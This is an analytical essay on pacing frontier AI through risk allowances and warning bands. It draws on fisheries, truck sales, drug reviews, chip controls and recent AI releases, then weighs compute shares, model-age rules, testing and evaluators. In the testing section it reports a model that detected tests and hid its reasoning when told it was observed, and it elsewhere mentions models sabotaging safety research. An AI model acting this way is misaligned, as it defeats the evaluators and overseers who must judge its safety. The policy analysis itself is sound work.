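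With a risk allowance, developers could pledge to test for twelve weeks, and the regulator could penalise any that released after four. The penalty would discourage hurrying whatever the date of the stop. But the developers with the most to gain from a rush might refuse to sign, and in the worked example, one developer that hurried would shut out the other two.

### Remedies that need no bands

**Fixed shares.** A regulator could divide the allowance among the developers so that none could use up another's share. With 100 units at the start of the year, each of the three would get 33⅓, enough for five careful releases or three hurried ones. A developer that always hurried would therefore lose two of its own releases without reducing the number its rivals could make. This removes the contest between developers more directly than any other remedy here.

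But if the regulator waited until 14 units were left, each developer would get 4⅔, too few for even a careful release. Trading would solve this, because two developers could each buy 1⅓ units from the third and then release after full testing. The regulator would still have to decide who receives shares. Equal shares for today's three developers leave nothing for a fourth, and shares based on size favour the largest company.

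Shares that expire in December also give each developer its own deadline. A developer with 10 units left and no other need for them might as well use them on a hurried release. Letting it carry them over would remove that deadline but would also allow it to save up risk and take a lot of it at once. Shares would also leave in place two causes of racing that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates from the contest for a prize: developers discount the future, and much of the danger falls on other people.

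**Requiring approval before release** guards against overshoot but doesn't stop the rush. In the table, a developer has a reason to hurry under this rule even when it trusts its rivals completely. Much of that incentive comes from taking applications in order of arrival. A regulator could instead collect them until a fixed date and approve the least risky first. In the example, two careful releases at 6 units each would then be approved before a hurried one at 10, and the developer that hurried would get nothing.

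The drawback is that finished models have to wait for slower ones, and the assessors' ranking decides who may sell. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe. It also warns that a government could use these judgements to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove the bias. Requiring approval for releases would also leave developers free to rush the earlier stages of their work. The group similarly warns that companies might generate data before a pause on training and save it for later.

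**No exemption for late releases.** The regulator could require any model released in the last twelve weeks before the stop to complete its full testing, and make the developer withdraw it until it does. An early release would then gain only a few weeks of sales. But customers could lose a product they depend on, and that risk could deter them from signing up for any model released near the end. Developers who can predict the stop can also predict when the twelve weeks begin, and rush to release just before then. Withdrawal also does not work for a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone may already have a copy.

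A secret or random trigger would keep developers from timing a rush for the last week before the stop. In theory, rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can hold back for fear that the others will retaliate later, but this threat disappears in a final round that everyone can see coming. Secrecy about the trigger should not extend to what developers are doing, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' internal progress stays hidden for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

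A random stop would spread the rush out more than it would remove it, because the incentive to hurry would apply all year. Suppose the stop has a 2% chance of arriving in any week. A developer that adds eight weeks of testing then has about a 15% chance of missing its release. At 5% a week, that chance rises to 34%, about the same as the smallest gain from hurrying under a check beforehand in the worked example.

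*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave when they do not know when a game will end. Participants played in pairs, and each unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps while a safe choice moved them 1. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices carried a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

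Players in every group often chose the unsafe option, even at 90%. The planned comparison found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. If that move was unsafe, the estimated odds that the player would also choose unsafe nearly doubled. Players who were ahead took fewer risks in some conditions, but that result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A random end did not prevent unsafe play, but the experiment had no group with a known end, so we can't tell whether a known end would have been worse.

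A secret trigger would also remove the main advantage of a hard stop, which is that outsiders can check it. The regulator could partly restore that advantage by lodging the figure with an auditor at the start of the year and publishing it afterwards. It would still have to set the trigger above zero to avoid overshoot. If it picked the trigger at random between 0 and 20 units, it would leave 10 units unused on average, more than enough for another careful release.

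## Evidence of hurrying before known limits

There are records of how fishing crews, truck buyers, drug reviewers and chip buyers acted when they knew a limit was coming. None of these limits was on catastrophic risk, so each case can test only part of the argument that a known stop encourages people to rush. There is much less evidence about AI developers, because few laws have yet set a date that gives them a reason to hurry.

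### Halibut

For decades the Pacific halibut fishery had a hard stop on a shared allowance. The International Pacific Halibut Commission, set up by Canada and the United States, fixed a catch limit for each area and closed the area once the fleet reached the limit. One crew could take any fish that another left in the water, so the fishery is a test of whether sharing an allowance makes people hurry.

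Pacific halibut fishermen did begin to hurry, but not at once. *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery, 1977–1992* (Hoag, Peltonen and Sadorus, 1993) records that seasons in the two main areas lasted at least 30 days, and often more than 200, between 1932 and 1976. Fishermen had a voluntary scheme for spreading their fishing over the season, but it ended after 1976 because an influx of newcomers and part-timers did not follow its rules. The American fleet kept growing, to 4,270 active boats by 1990, and better hooks and navigation made each boat more effective.

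In the central Gulf of Alaska, the halibut fleet took 47 days to catch 11.2 million pounds in 1977. In September 1991 it landed 12.1 million pounds in one day, in an area with slightly different boundaries. The commission had tried to prevent this by splitting the season into several short openings, but crews raced in each one. From 1980 it also barred boats from an opening if they had set lines for other species in the previous 72 hours, partly because crews were using that time to scout for halibut.

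The race made the limit harder to enforce. In south-east Alaska, the fleet caught 3.5 million pounds of halibut in a five-day opening in 1982, close to the limit of 3.4 million. The next year, with the same limit and another five-day opening, it caught 6.4 million pounds, 88% over the limit. The commission couldn't close the fishery in time, even though it could weigh halibut on the dock, which is far easier than estimating the risk of an AI model.

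By 1987 the commission also had the opposite problem. After two one-day openings in the central Gulf, 3.8 million pounds of the limit remained, but the fleet was catching 12 to 15 million pounds in an unrestricted day. Rather than leave the fish uncaught, the commission capped each boat's catch at 20,000 pounds for one more day, and the fleet finished about 1% over the limit. Owners of large boats complained because many small boats couldn't carry 20,000 pounds, so the cap restricted only the large ones. From 1988 the commission set separate caps for eight sizes of boat.

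Canada limited its fleet to 435 licences in 1979, but its season still shrank from 58 days in 1981 to 10 in 1990. In 1991 it changed the rule and gave each boat its own share of the catch, while Alaska kept the old rule.

| Year | Canada: days open | Canada: catch and limit (million lb) | Central Gulf of Alaska: days open | Central Gulf of Alaska: catch and limit (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
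| 1982 | 61 | 5.5 of 5.4 | 11 | 13.5 of 14.0 |
| 1986 | 15 | 11.2 of 11.2 | 4 | 32.8 of 28.1 |
| 1990 | 10 | 8.6 of 7.8 | 3 | 28.8 of 31.0 |
| 1991 | 213 | 7.2 of 7.4 | 2 | 22.9 of 26.6 |
| 1992 | 238 | 7.6 of 8.0 | 4 | 26.8 of 26.6 |

The Canadian fleet exceeded its limit, sometimes only slightly, in every year from 1981 to 1990. It stayed below the limit in the first two years with individual shares. The shares may not be the only reason, since Canada also began to monitor catches extensively. But the longer season is hard to explain without the shares, given that the Alaskan fleet was still racing. Alaska adopted individual quotas in 1995, and NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists an open season of eight months from that year on.

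Halibut is the most famous case and could be an extreme one. *Slowing the race to fish*, by the economists Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, describes a broader test that they published in *Nature* in 2017. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed. On average, fisheries with shares took about one month longer to land 80% of the year's catch, Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. The three economists argue that a cap on the industry's total catch does nothing to remove the reason for racing and can make the race worse.

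A month is a much smaller change than the one in Canada. Some of the 39 fisheries already had rules that stretched their seasons. In a handful, the season became shorter, mostly for cheaper species in fisheries where crews held shares of several species. Birkenbach suggests that crews caught the cheap fish quickly to leave time for the valuable ones. An AI company with its own share of a risk allowance might likewise hurry a minor model to free its testers for a major one.

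A shorter season isn't necessarily more dangerous, so the claim that hurry adds risk needs its own evidence. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) looked at how often crews began trips in bad weather. After individual quotas replaced the race for sablefish, the annual rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%. The rate of safety incidents reported by the US Coast Guard fell by 87%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*.

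These are large drops, although other safety improvements may explain part of them. Crews sailed into gales to get their share of the fish even though they were risking their own lives. AI developers have even less reason to hold back when most of the danger falls on others.

### Trucks bought ahead of a standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced much stricter exhaust limits for new heavy trucks, starting with the 2007 model year. Trucks already in use were exempt, which gave buyers a reason to buy before the limits took effect. Because they weren't competing for shares of a fixed allowance, the case tests whether such an exemption is enough to cause a rush by itself.

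The saving from buying early was modest compared with the price of a large truck, which could be well over $100,000. The agency expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

In *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) use monthly American sales of the heaviest class of freight truck to estimate that buyers brought forward 31,164 purchases to avoid the standard. In the working-paper version (2017), they predicted each month's sales between 1991 and 2015 from economic output, oil prices, the year and the season, and then looked for months that departed from the prediction. Sales ran about 4,450 a month above the prediction in the seven months before the standard and about 5,230 a month below it in the seven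 months after, compared with about 14,400 sales in an average month. The increase and the slump roughly cancelled out, which suggests that companies bought trucks earlier but did not buy more of them.

The early purchases caused up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. The extra trucks limited the harm by lowering freight rates and pushing some of the oldest, dirtiest trucks out of service. A rushed AI release might similarly replace a worse model, but a developer can just as easily keep both running.

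The strength of this evidence is disputed. Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar effect in the last six months before an earlier diesel standard, when truck production was up 20 to 23%. Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in the trade press (*2007 Truck Market*) that industry analysts put the rush before the 2007 standard at around 55,000 trucks. But the consultancy ERM (2022) examined the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards and concluded that its models of production and sales generally did not support the idea of early buying.

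ERM compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered that comparison and rejected it because the two markets respond differently to oil prices and the economy. They found no other suitable comparison group, since Canada had adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico followed a year later. Their estimate therefore depends on how well their model predicts what sales just before a financial crisis would have been without the standard.

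The dates are also a problem. The working paper dates the start of the standard to July 2007, but Smith and Lockridge wrote in March 2007 that buyers had already moved purchases from 2007 into 2006. If they are right, most of the seven months before July were part of the slump.

Three environmental groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, paid for ERM's study. In *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic*, the Union argues that four earlier studies of the 2007 standard disagree about the size and timing of any effect, and notes that industry funded two of them. However, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins worked for another environmental group, the Environmental Defense Fund, which had no obvious interest in finding that a clean-air rule caused a rush to buy. Some early buying before 2007 seems likely, but the figure of 31,164 is much less certain than it looks.

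Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing in new standards or rewarding early compliance, because buyers hurry to avoid a sudden jump in cost. Their reasoning is the basic argument for warning bands, although they did not test a phased standard.

### Drug reviewers and their deadlines

In drug regulation, it was the reviewers who hurried. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, has aimed to decide on most applications within a fixed time, which for an ordinary new drug was at first twelve months and later ten. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug isn't automatically approved, but the agency has to answer to Congress for its record.

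Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks just before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

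Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

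Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they might have caused more trouble whenever the FDA approved them. Neither study could rule this out, because neither could assign deadlines at random. Still, the pile-up of approvals is good evidence that the deadlines changed what reviewers did.

This matters for the proposal to collect applications until a fixed date and approve the least risky first, because assessors may have to judge several models at once against their own deadline. They would need the right to take longer without the delay counting as approval.

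### Chips bought ahead of export controls

Chinese technology companies have repeatedly bought AI chips before the United States could restrict them. Washington first limited sales of the most advanced chips in October 2022, and the chip designer Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the A800. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The companies feared new controls, which Washington issued on 17 October 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that Nvidia might have to cancel about $5 billion of orders for 2024.

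The same thing happened with the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the new rules. *The Information* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell them. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement, $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

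The buyers did not know the date of either rule, but they rushed because they suspected one was coming, so keeping a trigger secret may not prevent a rush. Companies could keep using the chips they already had, but their undelivered orders were cancelled. A regulator can therefore weaken a rush by applying a rule to everything not yet delivered.

Chinese companies bought H20s in early 2025 partly because they feared controls, but also because many wanted to run models from the developer DeepSeek. The order figures don't show how much each reason contributed. Buying a chip is also less dangerous than releasing a poorly tested model. The closest parallel is developers stocking up on data or computing power before a training pause they know is coming.

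### AI releases and new laws

No documented case shows AI developers rushing to release models before a safety trigger. Their best opportunity to do so thus far came before 2 August 2025, when the European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began. Models already on the market by then had until 2 August 2027 to comply, while later ones had to comply immediately, so releasing early could give a developer two more years to comply.

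Several developers released models shortly before the deadline. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and two Chinese developers followed, Moonshot with Kimi K2 on 11 July and Zhipu with GLM-4.5 on 28 July. But other models came out just after it. On 11 July, OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety tests without setting a new date, and it released them on 5 August. It released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also came out on 5 August. OpenAI was probably not hurrying to beat the deadline, since it let two major releases miss it by less than a week.

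This is only weak evidence against a rush before a hard stop, because the developers had little to gain from hurrying. Most of the duties concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment. The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed a voluntary code of practice that committed them to much of the same work. None of the rules limited how many models could come out after the date, so developers did not risk losing the chance to release a model by waiting.

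Releases were more frequent before California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The law is a weak explanation for this clustering because it mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, so releasing early would have spared them little. Competition better explains at least one of the releases. After Gemini 3 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" inside the company to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 followed within two weeks.

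Coincidence can also produce clusters. Suppose five developers each release major models at random times, averaging one every thirteen weeks. The chance of four or more releases in any four-week period is about 7%, so such a cluster would occur about once a year even if no developer timed its releases around a date or another developer's plans.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether developers will hurry releases to beat it. No reports describe them doing so. Like California's law, the act relies mostly on published safety plans and incident reports, so even a clear absence of hurried releases would be weak evidence of how developers would act if a law were about to block releases.

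### Testing cut short by rivals

There is much better evidence that developers hurry when no rule is coming. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

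In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, where they had once had months. One GPT-4 tester had been given six months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure to release new models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before the model's release that month, and cautioned that its testing time had been relatively short.

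These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, nearly all of them concern one company, and they do not show that shorter testing caused harm. Automated tests may find in a day what people once took weeks to find, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. Still, the cut from six months to a few days is far larger than the hurried developers' cut from twelve weeks to four in the worked example, and it happened without a regulator's trigger.

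Developers would therefore already be in a hurry when a risk allowance began. Even a developer with its own share of the allowance would want to release before a rival took its customers. A regulator would find it hard to tell how much of the hurry its rule had caused. A rush caused by the rule should produce extra releases before the trigger and a slump afterward, as with the truck sales, while hurry caused by rivals should follow their launches at any time of year. To separate the two, the regulator would need figures on how long each developer tested its models before the allowance was announced, which developers do not routinely publish.

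## What each warning band can require

A restriction belongs in a warning band only if it reduces something that uses up the allowance. Over any period, the units used are roughly

*n* × *r* + *s* + *i*

Here *n* is the number of new releases, and *r* is the risk each one adds, including from its use for the rest of the year. Older models that stay in service add *s*. Developers add *i* through their own training, testing and research with unreleased models. In the worked example, *r* was 6 or 10 units, the regulator had already reserved enough for *s*, and *i* was zero.

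Suppose instead that over three months developers make two careful releases using 6 units each, older models use 1 unit a month, and internal work uses 2 units a month. The total is 12 + 3 + 6, or 21 units. Blocking one release would save 6 units, and halving internal work would save 3. Less internal research should also mean fewer releases, but only months later.

Restrictions can also move risk from one part of the sum to another. For instance, a developer that has to withhold a model from customers may use it for its own research.

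| Restriction | What it mainly reduces | What it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute for customers | Internal use, and later the number of releases | Continued deployment |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Internal use, and later the risk per release | Spread of useful research to rivals |
| Model-age rule or waiting period | Internal use, and later the number of releases | Continued deployment, if developers release models sooner |
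| Minimum testing time | Risk per release | Internal use during the tests |
| Outside evaluators | Errors in the count | Little |
| Proof of safeguards | Number of releases and risk per release | Internal use of models held back |
| Staged access and withheld functions | Risk per release and continued deployment | Internal use of models held back |

### Shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project, which also proposed the monthly risk cap, suggests slowing research by controlling how companies use their computing power. Each company would have to spend at least 70% of it serving outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

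*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. If real companies resemble this one, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would cut their research compute by more than nine-tenths.

Companies have to publish the research they do with the safety share because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Most projects mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than the regulator. Publication makes the distinction less important, because a company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost of the work and then hand the results to its competitors.

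If companies must publish everything, they will keep their best code out of safety experiments and learn less about the models they actually sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that any progress on capabilities was still published. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the exemptions worked.

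A company could evade the customer share by selling access to an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and sends the data back. It could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project wants companies to give up both practices and wants auditors inside each company to verify that they have. Even then, engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

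Larsen and Dean describe how the checking might work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, hours used and person responsible. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, adjust for the power of different chips, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

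If Larsen and Dean mean 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the AI Futures Project's shares leave for capabilities research, so a company could double its research compute without anyone noticing. Their own proposal caps capabilities research at a looser 15%, where an error of that size matters less. They roughly estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by a year.

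### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another way to slow research is to make developers do it with older models. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. This would prevent a new model with hidden aims from sabotaging safety work or passing those aims to its successor during the nine months after its training.

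Ideally, the group would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Developers could still do safety research with new models inside the published share, where everyone could see the results.

Auditors would need to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. A new model that fixes a fault in training software is assisting research, while one that fixes the payroll system isn't. Many cases are harder to classify, such as fixing a tool that every engineer in the company uses.

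Waiting periods are a milder version of the same rule. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for a law barring developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, though Amodei said the company might extend it. The wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and alignment, security and other safety work are exempt.

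*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time these waits would gain, but for different milestones.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
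| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delays can exceed the wait itself because each generation of models starts later than it would have. They are still short because, according to Gould and Bostock, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait is much shorter than that. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their apparent consistency isn't independent confirmation of either.

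Lifland also generously assumed that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of modest updates to its researchers, none of which counts as significant by itself. An agency would therefore have to compare each update with the last model that completed the full wait, rather than with the previous update. The developer could also dispute when training ended, since developers keep adjusting a model long after the main training run.

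A company could also use the exemption for safety work to get around the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, complains that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. That is a fair objection to a voluntary rule. A law could have outside auditors decide instead, but they would face the same ambiguity that led the AI Futures Project to rely on publication.

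Compute caps slow research immediately, while limits on which models may do research have more effect later, when AI does most of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two as about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly ahead, and would use both, leaving politics aside. This suits warning bands, because a regulator could introduce one early and add the other as the allowance falls.

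### Testing and outside evaluators

In the worked example, testing for twelve weeks instead of four saves 4 units per release, so a minimum testing time is an obvious requirement for an early band. It would also prevent developers from rushing tests to beat a rival. But no prominent proposal seems to set a number of weeks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed in June mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

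If the regulator sets only a minimum time, a developer can let the weeks pass without doing much, so the regulator would need to specify the tests as well. But even thorough tests might not save the 4 units. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

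Running the same tests for more weeks would not have solved that problem. Outside evaluators might help more, because they could see how a developer trained its model and how the model behaves in daily use inside the company. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them. Anthropic promised to do this voluntarily in September, and OpenAI said it would too. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

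Companies have given outsiders less access than they promised, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. He thinks they aren't necessarily hiding anything sinister, since they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because the company could wipe an auditor's memory afterwards so that it takes no secrets to its next client. But the AI auditor would have to be trustworthy, and audits are needed partly because nobody yet knows how far to trust such systems.

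Evaluators make the count more accurate, though they save no units directly. Without them, the regulator could not check compute shares, waiting periods or exemptions. They should be in place while the allowance is still full, because they need time to learn how a company works and to record how it behaves before the restrictions begin.

### Proof of safeguards

A stricter requirement is for the developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before it builds or releases a more capable model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a version of this on the same day as Amodei's essay. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that they want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

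At the first threshold, the developer would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Astra's behaviour in testing suggests this standard would be hard to meet, at least if someone other than the developer applied it.

OpenAI wants to place the thresholds using perplexity, together with other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If the words that actually come next have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

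perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures.

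Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Comparison is hard partly because companies' models divide text into different pieces, which changes the result. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

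The measure's failure to capture reasoning is the more serious gap for a regulator. A developer close to a threshold could train its model to reason for longer, and the model might get much better at breaking into computer networks while its perplexity stayed the same. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale of capability, and it would be useful as one of several tests.

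Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. A regulator could settle all three within a warning band. Deciding what counts as proof is harder. In August, the AI Futures Project thought rules based on risk assessment were probably best in the long run, if regulators had time to prepare. By November it was more firmly against using them soon. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that assessors would rely on unprincipled judgement under pressure from companies to approve, and that dangerous models would go ahead with official approval.

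Westover also expects such a rule to give developers less reason to run tests in which a model might behave badly, since that behaviour could block a release. And a rule that only blocks dangerous releases does nothing to stop people from stealing a model, or the research behind it, before release.

If Westover is right that nobody can supply the proof, a regulator who insisted on it would in effect bring the hard stop forward to the edge of the band, and one who accepted weaker evidence would restrict nobody. Compute shares avoid this problem because they require much less judgement, and they apply equally to every company.

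### Limits on deployment

Restrictions on who can use a model, and for what, take effect much sooner than limits on research. OpenAI restricted both the users and the uses of Astra. At launch, it announced that access would begin on 3 September with a limited group of organisations and widen over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and companies that build products on the model. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak.

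The staging lasted only days, so OpenAI can't have had much time to learn from the first users. Withholding functions matters more, because it reduces risk for as long as the filters work. A regulator could demand longer stages and specify what evidence a developer needs before widening access.

In the worked example, suppose that 2 of the 6 units for a careful release come from functions that the developer could withhold. A restricted release would then use 4 units. The 14 units left are too few for three ordinary careful releases, which need 18, but three restricted releases need only 12. All three developers could then release something, and 2 units would remain. Opening the withheld functions to the public later would use another 2 units per developer, so only one of the three could do so that year.

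The most attractive thing about deployment limits is that they let the regulator divide a release into smaller amounts of risk, which makes scarce units go further. However, the figure of 2 units depends on how well the filters hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models by late November. According to Tech Trenches, the company was waiting for better filters against misuse.

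The restrictions on Astra applied to customers and left OpenAI free to use the model internally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly distinguishes delaying releases from slowing research. If companies hold models back for longer but keep building, capabilities grow as fast as before. The article identifies one benefit of delay, that Chinese developers would have less to copy. If copying gives them about six months of progress, delaying American releases by an extra six months could set them back by roughly that much. Neither customer restrictions nor delayed releases reduce the risk from models inside the companies that made them.

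### More customers and less research

Moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers lowers the risk a company takes in building its next model, but it also raises the risk of running its present ones. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 19% raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

Which effect is larger depends on the models. Suppose a company's models in service use 2 units a month, and risk grows in proportion to customers' compute use. The reallocation would raise this to about 5.4 units, so the company would have to cut the risk from research by more than 3.4 units a month to reduce its total. The added risk may be trivial if the new demand is mostly for translation and customer service, but the proportional estimate could be too low if the demand comes from autonomous agents with access to bank accounts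 and company networks.

In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share for misuse classifiers also rises from 4% to 11%. The increase keeps pace with growth in customers but won't help much with dangers the classifiers can't recognise.

Model-age rules create a smaller version of the same problem. A developer that can't yet use a new model for research has a strong reason to sell it in the meantime. The AI Futures Project sees this as a benefit, because the public would get new models before companies used them to build the next ones, and society would have longer to respond. With a risk allowance, the earlier release also uses more units. And if another AI developer is a customer, the model is still used for AI research by that company. A rule that also covered outside users would prevent this, but auditors would then have to examine what customers do with the model.

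For a total allowance, the customer share is a better restriction early in the year than late, because it makes little sense to push developers towards more deployment when few units are left. Developers could instead put the spare compute into safety research or leave it idle, although idle chips lose money and give companies a reason to press for an early end to the restriction.

### Time is worth more later

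A restriction that slows research by a constant proportion adds most of the delay in the early, slower stages. Suppose that at full speed AI would take twelve months to get halfway from automated coding to superintelligence, and three months to cover the second half, because by then AI systems do most of the research. A rule that halves the speed throughout would add twelve months to the first half and three to the second, so four-fifths of the delay would come while models are less capable.

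The AI Futures Project would prefer faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability, because rapid progress is more dangerous near the end and more capable models can contribute more to safety research and government during any extra months. By its estimates, the nine-month rule achieves this better than fixed compute shares, because being stuck with an old model is a bigger disadvantage when models improve quickly.

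This favours progressively tighter bands over a single unchanging rule. It also counts against leaving developers entirely free until a late stop, at least if the stop would come too late to use the extra time well. But there are reasons to begin restrictions early. The AI Futures Project admits that where security is weak, more time at low capability may be safer, because thieves get less from each theft. Westover compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to braking at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be slower than the driver expected. An early, mild restriction would also give regulators practice before they needed to enforce a severe one.

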